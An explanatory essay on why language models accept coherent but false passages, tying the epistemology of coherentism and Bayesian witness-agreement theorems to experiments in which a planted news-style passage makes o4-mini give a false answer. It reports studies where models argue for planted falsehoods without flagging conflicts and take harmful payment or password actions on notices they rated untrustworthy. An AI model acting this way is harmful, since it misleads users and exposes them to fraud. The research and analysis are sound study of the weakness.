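# Coherence-driven belief updating in language models and how it can be exploited

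## Coherence, correspondence and what it means for a model to believe

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use these models to answer questions, and often supply a document with the question, such as a search result, news story or email. Coherence-driven belief updating is a model's tendency to accept a claim because it fits the rest of the text it is given, whether or not the claim is true. This tendency is useful when the text is true, because the model can use information that wasn't in its training data, but it also lets someone who writes false text steer the model.

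In one example from *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. With no document to read, it correctly answered Xavier Becerra. They then added a fluent passage, written like a news report, that named Julián Castro instead. When told to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted, o4-mini stayed with Becerra. When told to check that the passage was sufficient, relevant and internally consistent, and then to rely mainly on it, o4-mini answered Castro.

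The instruction to put the passage first surely mattered. But the check didn't help, because a well-written false report is internally consistent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had already found that models tended to resist false passages made by crudely swapping names and to accept coherent ones.

### Truth and justification

One can object to the answer "Castro" because it is false, or because the consistency of a passage is a poor reason to abandon a correct answer. Philosophers address the first objection in the theory of truth and the second in the theory of justification. People often conflate the two objections, and the word "coherence" is used in both theories.

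On the correspondence theory of truth, a claim is true when it matches the facts. "Biden picked Becerra" is true because Biden picked Becerra, regardless of what anyone writes about it. On the coherence theory, a claim is true when it coheres with some specified set of claims. Its defenders disagree about which set. The options described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* include what people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry and what an omniscient being would believe. A single news story is a poor candidate for the set, so even a coherence theorist about truth has good reason to call the Castro answer false.

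Justification concerns a believer's grounds for a belief. Suppose someone who has never heard of Becerra reads the Castro story in a newspaper with a good record. Their new belief is false, but few people would call them unreasonable for holding it. A lucky guess is true but unjustified. Foundationalism is the view that justification rests on some beliefs that are supported by something other than further beliefs, such as experience. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by fitting into a coherent system of beliefs.

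Most modern coherentists claim only that coherence justifies beliefs, not that it makes them true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they typically either accept the correspondence theory of truth or take the notion of truth for granted, though many still regard coherence as a sign of truth. The current disagreement is about whether coherence alone can justify a belief or whether justification needs some contact with the facts.

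Coherentism is a minority position among epistemologists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, and is probably widely accepted only in the study of moral knowledge. The problem that drew people to it is still real.

### The regress problem and BonJour's criteria

Someone who believes Becerra got the job may say they read it in a newspaper, and that they trust the newspaper because it has been right before. Each of these reasons is another belief, which seems to need a reason of its own. The regress problem is that if this chain never ends, nobody with a finite mind could justify any belief.

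Foundationalists hold that the chain of justification comes to an end. In the version that goes back to Descartes, it ends in self-evident truths, but very little of what people reasonably believe is self-evident or follows from what is. In a milder version, it ends in experience, which gives a belief some support that later evidence can overturn. Donald Davidson objected that defenders of this idea had never explained what relation between an experience and a belief allows the experience to justify the belief.

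The obvious alternative is to let the chain bend into a circle, so that A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A. That looks hopeless. Someone who doubts A will get nothing from an argument that ends by assuming it. Laurence BonJour's solution, in a book of 1985, was to give up the picture of a chain. On his account what people justify in the first place is a whole system of beliefs, by its coherence, and a particular belief inherits its standing from the system. (It presumably has to contribute something. A stray belief that fits badly with an otherwise tight system shouldn't get the benefit of its neighbours.)

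All this needs an account of coherence, and consistency is too weak. "Vipers have brains" and "Chile is a country" are consistent, and neither lends the other any support. A. C. Ewing, writing in 1934, also required each belief in the set to follow logically from the rest, which is too strong. Take three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns the type of gun the robber used, and John paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. They plainly hang together, yet none of them follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis relaxed the requirement in 1946, asking only that each claim be more probable given the others. BonJour thought no single test would do and gave five criteria:

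1. A coherent system is logically consistent.
2. It is also consistent in its probabilities. It shouldn't contain a belief together with the belief that the first is very unlikely to be true.
3. Coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections between beliefs.
4. It falls to the extent that the system splits into parts with few connections between them.
5. It falls with the number of unexplained anomalies.

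BonJour says little about how to weigh these criteria against each other when one system does better on connections and another on anomalies. Taken at face value, the third criterion also makes a system more coherent just for being big, because larger systems have room for more connections. A long fabrication would then be more coherent than a short one. Dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs would be one way to fix this.

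Coherence in this sense differs from probabilistic coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't breaks those rules. But the rules allow someone to be 99% confident that Biden picked Castro, as long as they are 1% confident that he didn't.

### Isolation and alternative systems

A skilled writer of false news can satisfy all five criteria within one article. The two standard objections to coherentism build on this point.

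The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be cut off from the world however coherent it is. The coherence theory alone gives experience no role, which leaves it unclear why coherence should be a guide to truth. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there are conceivably others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough for justification, people who believed any of these systems would be justified, and coherence could hardly be a sign of truth.

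Moritz Schlick objected to coherence as a test of truth in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934). Anyone who takes the test seriously, he wrote, must consider "arbitrary fairy stories to be as true as a historical report", provided the stories are consistent. He pointed out that one can always make a set of conflicting statements consistent by dropping some of them, and that dropping different ones yields a different consistent system.

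Lai and Huang's materials come close to reproducing this experimentally. For each question, they had another model write one passage supporting the true answer and one supporting a planted false answer, matched in length and both in news style. A reader with no other knowledge would have very little basis for choosing between them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the isolation objection directly to AI, arguing that a system can be internally coherent yet systematically disconnected from the world. It also argues that a justified belief should guide effective action, a requirement the classical debate mostly left out. A craftsman whose skill comes reliably from experience, but who can't explain it, meets this requirement but not the one for coherence.

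Coherentists anticipated the objections, and the influential ones answered in much the same way, by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. For Lewis, these were "supposed facts asserted", such as reports from witnesses or memory. For BonJour, they were "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference, as when someone looks up and sees that it's raining.

Nicholas Rescher described a procedure for sorting "truth-candidates", which are claims with at least something in their favour. Suppose the candidates are that Biden picked Becerra, that he picked Castro, and that he picked exactly one person. Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. Rescher's procedure is to collect the largest consistent subsets, here the three pairs, and accept the most plausible one. Consistency rules out accepting all three claims, but plausibility decides which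 pair to accept, and Rescher's notion of plausibility has no obvious connection with mutual support.

Lewis thought the special beliefs needed some credibility of their own, however little. He argued that if memories carried no initial presumption in their favour, no amount of agreement among them would make them credible. On this view, called weak foundationalism, coherence can strengthen existing support but can't create it. BonJour disagreed. He held that agreement among truly independent witnesses would be enough to make their reports credible, even if no witness had any credibility alone. When the question is put in the usual probabilistic terms, Lewis was right, and BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

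If Lewis was right, judging a coherent text requires asking what outside the text supports any part of it. For a person, that support usually traces back to something someone saw or heard. A passage can mention eyewitnesses, but the mention is one more claim in the passage. In what follows, grounding means a connection between a belief and the facts that does not run only through other claims in the same text.

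### How a language model works, in outline

Whether a model has anything like grounding depends on how it works. A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and repeating these steps produces an answer of any length.

The computation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. In pre-training, developers gradually adjust the weights so that the model's probabilities match how text in a huge collection continues. Fine-tuning is further training. In one common kind, which uses human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

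In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed and only its context changes. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the question and any documents. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and can recall without reading it in the context. In the opening case, o4-mini had the same weights throughout, but "Becerra" came from its stored knowledge and "Castro" came from the passage in its context.

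As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to choose its answer.

### Whether models have beliefs

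Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is ever correct to attribute beliefs to a language model, for example by saying that o4-mini believed Becerra was the nominee and then changed its mind.

The simplest argument that language models have beliefs is that they know things, and to know something is to believe it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too hasty, because something can carry information without knowing anything. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

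Their own doubt is more fundamental and applies even to a model whose internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but there's nothing wrong with imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant when one isn't. The internal states of a pre-trained model seem closer to imagining, because their function is to predict text. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the training text best, a model with that picture would be working as it should. So truth isn't the standard for those states, and they aren't beliefs.

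Hofweber and colleagues limit this conclusion to models that have only been pre-trained. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers, a camera feed, or training text selected for its truth could give a model's states a new function. They concede that the link to truth may be indirect, since human raters reward what they believe is true.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have are about the statistics of tokens. That premise fits pre-training much better than it fits the models people now use, since fine-tuning often rewards whole answers for qualities other than matching a text.

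On the other side, Daniel Dennett argued that one might as well call a raccoon's informational state a belief, because the reasoning that predicts the animal's behaviour is the same whatever one calls the state. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into tests in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They checked whether a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate also accepts the same claim in other words, and whether it accepts that a viper therefore has a brain. The small models of the time, with around 100 million weights, did poorly, giving consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time.

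Current models do far better on a more demanding version. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each of a range of models 16 different requests about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision, and others for a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 responses depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

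This worked well for highly capable models. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results are good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do, at least on yes-or-no questions. But they show agreement among a model's own responses, which is itself a kind of coherence, and a model with a steady belief in something false could score just as well.

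Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read off a degree of belief more directly. Ask the model whether *p* is the case. Add up the probabilities it gives to every way of saying yes, and call the total *as(p)*. Do the same for every way of saying no, and call it *ds(p)*. The model's credence in *p*, or strength of belief, is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If "yes" and its variants get a probability of 0.6, "no" and its variants 0.2, and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. As its proponents acknowledge, the measure captures only the answers a model gives when asked, and it would fail for a model able to lie. Because the probabilities depend on the context, putting the Castro passage before the question can change the result without changing the weights.

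The holder of a belief might be the model itself, the model together with a particular context, or a persona the model has adopted. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then split the process into separate branches and questioned each one. The beliefs they inferred shifted meaningfully as the models reasoned, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute beliefs to one running instance of a model that the underlying model lacks.

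It is also unclear whether a model's words are enough to show what it believes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked models to rate false claims from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe") and treated the ratings as a measure of internal belief. Fabricated supporting evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, used similar ratings but described them only as expressed credibility, and their results support that caution. They had five models rate false notices about things like payments and passwords, then gave each model a user's request to act on the notice and simulated tools for doing so. The most careful model took the harmful action in 27% of the cases where it had rated the notice untrustworthy, and the least careful did so in 99%.

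Some of that may be obedience, since the user had asked for the action, and models took fewer harmful actions when Kanaan and colleagues removed the direct request. Skipping the rating step raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so asking a model for a judgement changes the behaviour that the judgement is meant to predict. Either way, a low rating is weak evidence that a model will behave as if a claim were false.

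The definition of belief that best suits this evidence is that a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it across situations. This definition allows belief to be a matter of degree and leaves open whether truth is the standard for a model's internal states. Most single experiments can't establish belief in this sense, because each records only an answer, a rating, an action or a probe reading, and these can disagree.

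By this standard, "Castro" was an answer o4-mini adopted, and there's no good reason to call it a belief, since the model still answered "Becerra" when given the same passage with different instructions. But asking the model to reflect didn't always undo this kind of switch. Lai and Huang picked 31 questions about more recent news on which o4-mini had switched in the same way, and asked it to set out what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer to 27 of them. It never mentioned its earlier answer or pointed out a conflict, and some of the longer replies argued for the false claim.

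## When agreement among reports is evidence of truth

Agreement between people who haven't spoken to each other is often good evidence that what they say is true. If three strangers separately tell the police that they saw the same man run out of a bank, the police have much better reason to look for him than if only one did. C. I. Lewis used cases like this in 1946 to explain how coherence could support a belief. Later philosophers restated his argument in terms of probability, which makes it possible to work out when agreement is evidence and how strong that evidence is.

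### Lewis's witnesses and BonJour's liars

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who "independently tell the same story". One report alone may hardly raise the probability of the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. Their agreement is unsurprising if the story is true. But a witness who makes something up could say any of a very large number of things, so several witnesses are very unlikely to invent the same falsehood. It would be like drawing repeatedly from a large lot of marbles and getting the one white marble every time.

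Lewis required that the witnesses be independent and that each have at least a little credibility of their own. Without the first condition, in a line quoted in Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002), "unreliable reporters would be working in the interest of truth" whenever they met to make their stories match. BonJour rejected the second condition. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* quotes him as claiming that enough agreement would eventually leave truth-telling as "the only available explanation", even if everyone knew the witnesses to be habitual liars.

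### Why useless reports stay useless together

To settle the dispute, let *A* be the claim in question, *E*₁ the fact that the first witness reports *A*, and *E*₂ the fact that the second witness does. Conditional independence is the standard way of stating that the witnesses are independent:

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid A) = P(E_1 \mid A) \times P(E_2 \mid A)$$

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg A) = P(E_1 \mid \neg A) \times P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

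On Olsson's account, two witnesses' reports are independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact it describes. For someone who already knows whether *A* is true, hearing one witness then doesn't help predict what the other will say. But someone who doesn't know should expect a decent second witness to agree with a decent first one, since the first report makes *A* more likely.

Reports can fail this condition in two ways. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe a murder inquiry in which one source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another says the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third says the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together, but they are weak evidence if the sources met beforehand to concoct the story. They are also weak evidence if all three sources saw only the jacket and two of them reported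 what they inferred from it, because the three reports then rest on a single observation, even though nobody colluded or lied.

BonJour's claim that the witnesses need no credibility becomes a condition called nonfoundationalism, on which neither report alone changes the probability of *A*:

$$P(A \mid E_1) = P(A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \mid E_2) = P(A)$$

If every probability involved lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two conditions together settle what agreement can do:

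1. By Bayes' theorem, P(*A* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₁ | *A*) P(*A*) / P(*E*₁). Nonfoundationalism makes the left side equal to P(*A*), so P(*E*₁ | *A*) = P(*E*₁). The witness is as likely to report *A* when it is true as they are overall, and therefore just as likely when it is false. The same goes for *E*₂.
2. Conditional independence allows the probabilities of the two reports to be multiplied, so P(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *A*) = P(*E*₁ | *A*) P(*E*₂ | *A*) = P(*E*₁) P(*E*₂). The same calculation for ¬*A* gives the same result.
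3. Since the probability of both reports is P(*E*₁) P(*E*₂) whether or not *A* is true, that is also their overall probability, P(*E*₁, *E*₂).
4. Applying Bayes' theorem to both reports at once gives

$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E_1, E_2)} = P(A)$$

So Lewis was right. Michael Huemer gave the first argument of this kind in 1997, for witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different claims. The extension matters because, outside a courtroom, coherent reports rarely repeat one another. In James van Cleve's example, someone remembers a commotion in the night, a smell of skunk and a lid on the garbage can, and these different memories fit with the trash they now see strewn about.

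The result can seem hard to believe. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and twenty witnesses, none of whom has any individual credibility, all name Smith, though each could have named someone else. The probability that Smith did it is still 10%.

People who think the probability must be higher are probably picturing witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars, and such witnesses do have credibility. Suppose a truth-teller always names the culprit and a liar names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If Smith is guilty, such a witness has a 50% chance of naming him. If he is innocent, the chance is half of one in nine, or about 5.6%. One such report therefore raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%.

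A report carries no information only when the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, reports Tomoji Shogenji's explanation of why agreement among such witnesses doesn't help. If Smith is innocent, the chance that three liars would all name Smith is only 1 in 729. But three witnesses are also 729 times less likely to all be truth-tellers than to all be liars, so the two numbers cancel.

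### Ways of defending BonJour

Roche suggests that BonJour used "no credibility" differently, to mean that a single report leaves the probability of its claim at exactly 50%. In the case of the ten suspects, one such report would be strong evidence of Smith's guilt, and two would raise its probability to 90%. On this reading, BonJour and Lewis could both be right.

Roche also argues that coherentists never needed to deny credibility in the statistical sense. He adapts BonJour's case of Norman, whose reliable clairvoyance, which he doesn't know he has, leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Norman's belief is a good indicator of where the President is, but coherentists would still call it unjustified because none of his other beliefs supports it. This argument may well save coherentism as a theory of what justifies a belief, but it doesn't show that agreement can be evidence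 without a link between the reports and the facts.

Huemer came to think that his own proof didn't refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he proposed replacing both conditions. The purpose of requiring independence was to exclude witnesses who simply repeat each other, and for that, he argued, a weaker condition will do:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) > P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)$$

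Once the first witness has asserted *A*, the second is more likely to concur if *A* is true than if it is false. With this condition and the original nonfoundationalism, agreement does raise the probability of *A*. Unfortunately, so does joint silence. If each witness asserts *A* equally often whether or not it is true, but they assert it together more often when it is true, then they must also more often both fail to assert it when it is true. Huemer therefore restated nonfoundationalism as well:

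$$P(A \mid E_1, \neg E_2) = P(A \mid E_2, \neg E_1) = P(A)$$

Now a witness's report is worthless as evidence only if the other witness doesn't back it up. These conditions allow agreement to raise the probability of *A*, and they no longer imply that silence is evidence for *A*.

This probably doesn't give BonJour what he wanted. When someone has heard only the first witness, the second may still agree, which would raise the probability of *A*, or not agree, which would leave it at P(*A*). The average of the two is above P(*A*), so the first report already had some credibility when it came in, which is all Lewis asked for. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

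Other defences consider a different kind of agreement or use a different framework. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, showed that the result doesn't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. That seems right, because if two strangers both mention that the robber had a limp, they have probably seen the same man. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, drew on Paul Thagard's computer model, in which claims gain acceptability by explaining each other, to argue that BonJour's trouble comes from the probabilistic framework. But one of Thagard's principles gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so his theory isn't a pure coherence theory either.

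### An example in odds

Agreement among witnesses who have some credibility can be strong evidence. Suppose *A* has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each witness reports *A* with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A report is then three times as likely if *A* is true, so by Bayes' theorem each independent report multiplies the odds by 3.

| Evidence | Odds for *A* | Probability of *A* |
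|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| One report | 3 : 99 | 2.9% |
| Three independent reports | 27 : 99 | 21% |
| Five independent reports | 243 : 99 | 71% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 : 99 | 2.9% |
| Three reports with a 50% chance of sharing one source | 3.9 : 99 | 3.8% |
| Any number of independent reports from witnesses with no credibility | 1 : 99 | 1% |

A copied report adds no evidence for *A* because the copyist would have said the same thing whether or not *A* was true. Given the first report, the copy multiplies the odds of *A* by 1.

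The case of the uncertain source is the most realistic, because people seldom know whether three reports go back to one person. If the chance that they do is 50%, the three reports are only slightly stronger evidence than a single report. The probability of getting all three is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³, or 0.408, if *A* is true, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.104, if *A* is false. The ratio is 3.9, compared with 3 for a single report. The probability of *A* is therefore much closer to 2.9% than to 21%, which may surprise people who expect it to be about halfway between.

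This happens because agreement is also evidence of copying. Three independent witnesses would all report a falsehood less than 1% of the time, while one witness and two copyists would do so 20% of the time. Hearing three matching reports therefore raises the chance of a shared source from 50% to about 95%. Further matching reports lower the probability of *A* slightly, to 3.3% with five. Even a 10% initial suspicion of a shared source would cut the probability of *A* after three reports from 21% to below 9%. Whether language models allow for copying in this way is an empirical question.

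The example also shows a weakness in Lewis's position. He held that nobody needs to know how credible the individual reports are, as long as they have some credibility, because enough agreement will make up for low credibility. Olsson objected that the final probability depends on credibility as well as agreement. If each report were only 1.1 times as likely when *A* is true as when it is false, five independent reports would bring the probability to 1.6%, not 71%, and it would take 49 to get past 50%. Someone who knows only that the witnesses have some credibility can't tell whether five agreeing reports make *A* 1.6% or 71% likely.

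### Measuring coherence

So far the witnesses have all said the same thing. To ask whether more coherence means higher probability in general, we need a way to measure the coherence of claims that differ.

Lewis's own definition requires each claim to be more probable given the others, which is not enough. Olsson imagines a town where all and only the students like to party, all and only the people in their eighties watch birds, and only a very few students are in their eighties. The claims that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is in their eighties and watches birds meet Lewis's definition, because each follows from the rest. But the first two claims make the last two very unlikely.

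Philosophers have proposed many numerical measures. Shogenji's divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

$$C_S(A_1,\dots,A_n) = \frac{P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)}{P(A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n)}$$

A value above 1 means that the claims are true together more often than chance would have it. David Glass and Olsson separately suggested dividing by the probability that at least one of the claims is true:

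$$C_{GO}(A_1,\dots,A_n) = \frac{P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)}{P(A_1 \vee \dots \vee A_n)}$$

The Glass-Olsson measure runs from 0, when the claims can't all be true, to 1, when they coincide. The difference between the measures shows up in a robbery with ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses:

| What the two witnesses say | Probability that both are right | Shogenji | Glass-Olsson |
|---|---|---|---|
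| Both say Steve | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Both say Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| One says Steve, Martin or David, the other Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The Glass-Olsson measure gives every case of complete agreement the same score. Shogenji's measure gives a higher score when the claim agreed on is more specific and when more witnesses agree. Olsson (2018) suggests in *Bayesian Epistemology* that the Glass-Olsson measure tracks how far claims agree, while Shogenji's tracks how striking their agreement is. Researchers are far from agreeing on which measure is best.

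### The penguin argument

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that, on any measure of coherence, a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. Their example was a detective story involving an identical twin, but a simpler case makes the same point. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly, so one might suspect that somebody is wrong. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and now all three claims fit together well.

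Rick's claim makes the set more coherent, but it also adds another way for the set to be wrong. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals. A hundred are birds, five of the birds can't fly, and two of those five are penguins. None of the other 900 animals can fly. The probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.5%, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 0.2%. Shogenji's measure meanwhile rises from about 0.06 to about 11. (The Glass-Olsson measure falls, which looks like a defect in it. Adding a claim can never raise its value.)

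Klein and Warfield's arithmetic is correct, but they left out part of the evidence. Anyone assessing the larger set also knows that Rick made his report, which supports the other two. The right comparison is between the probability of two claims given two reports and the probability of three claims given three reports. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that the larger set can then be more probable, as it is here. If the speakers are independent and as reliable as the witnesses in the odds example, the probability rises from 1.5% for the pair to 1.8% for all three claims. If they report a truth with probability 0.9 and a falsehood with probability 0.1, it rises from 4.3% to 13.7%.

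Most philosophers frame the question as whether a measure of coherence is truth conducive. A measure is truth conducive if a more coherent set of reported claims is always more likely to be true as a whole than a less coherent set, given the reports and other things being equal. The reports must be independent and have some credibility. Their credibility must also be the same for both sets, since a less coherent story from reliable witnesses can easily be more likely to be true than a more coherent one from unreliable witnesses.

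### The impossibility results

No worthwhile measure passes even this test. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, start from a formula for the probability that *n* reported claims are all true. Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let *x* be the probability of a report if its claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. For independent witnesses who are all equally reliable,

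$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n \mid E_1,\dots,E_n) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_nx^n}$$

In the odds example *x* was 1/3, and the claims were identical, so that either none was false or all were. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims with the same prior probability of being true together:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Probability given the reports, *x* = 0.1 | Probability given the reports, *x* = 0.5 |
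|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 61% | 17% |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 65% | 15% |

The main danger with reliable witnesses is that exactly one of them is wrong, which is more likely in S. If the witnesses are unreliable, two mistakes are quite possible, and T is very vulnerable to those. The order flips at *x* = 0.2, when witnesses are five times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims and their prior probabilities, so it must rank S and T the same way however reliable the witnesses are. Any ranking it gives, including a tie, will therefore be wrong for some witnesses.

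Olsson's 2005 theorem needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. He holds the witnesses' probability of being reliable fixed and varies the claim's prior probability. Suppose each witness is either reliable and names the culprit, or unreliable and picks a suspect at random, and both name Smith. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the probability that Smith is guilty is 93% with ten suspects and 90% with two. If the chance is 10%, the order reverses, with 33% for ten suspects and 60% for two. Agreement on one of ten suspects is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but Smith's guilt has a lower prior probability. Any measure on which one of these agreements is more coherent than the other will therefore sometimes give the higher score to the less probable claim.

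The Glass-Olsson measure avoids this problem because it gives both agreements a value of 1. But it doesn't account for the number of witnesses. In one of Olsson's examples, two people report that a die came up one. In another, 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports a one or a two. The measure gives the two witnesses 1 and the hundred 0.5, though almost anyone would rather bet on what the hundred say.

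### What survives

People rely on coherence in science and in court, so it would be odd if it had no connection with truth. Some philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. Coherence may therefore be a reasonable rule of thumb, at least when the reports are independent. Roche proved that assuming a set of claims is coherent raises the probability of each claim in it, but the increase may be very small.

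In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, Olsson and Schubert (2007) examined instead what coherence implies about the reliability of the sources. On some measures, more coherence makes it more probable that the witnesses are reliable, at least in a standard kind of case. This matches how people come to trust strangers whose stories keep checking out. Stefan Schubert later proved that no measure has this property in general.

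Others reject a premise of the proofs. Huemer again objects to conditional independence. He also argues that other things are equal between two sets only if each claim in one has the same prior probability as the matching claim in the other, and the proofs fail under that requirement. The danger is that holding enough things fixed makes coherence truth conducive by definition. Bovens and Hartmann give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. On their account, one set is at least as coherent as another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability, in a comparison designed to isolate coherence from the prior probability of the claims. Many pairs of sets then can't be ranked. This seems the most natural response, since it preserves the ranking in clear cases and gives up only the assumption that every pair can be ranked.

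Huemer's remaining objection is to the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. When two witnesses independently assert *A*, they agree in the sense coherentists have in mind, but one witness asserting *A* twice does not count as such agreement, even though the content of the reports is the same in both cases.

### A text by one author

An article is much more like one witness asserting *A* twice than like two witnesses. Its sentences usually make different claims, but one person chose them all to fit together. None of the replies to the impossibility results helps here, because even the weaker conditions on independence require the later reports to depend on the facts.

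Suppose *E*₁ is now the author's assertion of *A*, and *E*₂ is the rest of the article, which supports it. How much *E*₂ adds to the evidence for *A* depends on the ratio of P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) to P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, ¬*A*). An author who is inventing a story will invent details to match, and an honestly mistaken author will tend to select and interpret details in light of the mistake. Either way the ratio will be close to 1, so *E*₂ adds little.

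It needn't be exactly 1, because liars do slip up. Suppose articles asserting *A* are consistent 99% of the time when *A* is true and 95% of the time when it is false. If the author's assertion is as strong as one report in the odds example, it raises the probability of *A* from 1% to 2.9%. Finding that the article is consistent then raises it to 3.1%, while finding a contradiction would have lowered it to 0.6%. So checking an article for consistency can be worthwhile, but mostly because it may reveal a contradiction. Even that benefit shrinks when fluent falsehoods are easy to produce, as they were for the model that wrote the Castro passage.

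Quoting several witnesses in one article adds little evidence. If an article says that three bystanders independently saw the same thing, the reader has only one report of their agreement, and an author willing to invent one bystander could as easily invent three. The agreement would be strong evidence if the reader had heard from the bystanders directly or had good reason to trust the author to quote real people. A longer, more specific article offers more claims to check, but checking them requires evidence from outside the article.

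## How examples in a prompt change a model's answers

Suppose someone gives a language model a list of quiz questions with only wrong answers, such as Rome for the capital of France and Seoul for the capital of Japan. The last question, about the capital of Spain, is left unanswered. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked directly may well answer "Lisbon" here, because a wrong answer fits the pattern of the list.

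In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its context, with no change to its weights. It is usually helpful. For example, a user can show a model three invoices with the totals picked out, and the model will pick out the total from a fourth. When the examples in a prompt agree with each other, that is very good evidence of what kind of prompt it is. But it is weak evidence about the world, because the examples generally all come from whoever wrote the prompt, like the sentences of a single article.

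### Inference about a hidden concept

Many researchers describe in-context learning as inference about something the text doesn't state. Call it a concept, *c*. It could be a task, a genre, or the kind of person who is speaking. Training gives the model some idea of how common each concept is, *p*(*c*), and of what text each one tends to produce, *p*(*x* | *c*). Given a context *x*, the probability of a continuation *y* is then

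$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The model considers how the text would continue under each concept and weights each possibility by how probable the context makes that concept. By Bayes' theorem, the contest between a concept *c* and its rival *c*′ comes down to

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

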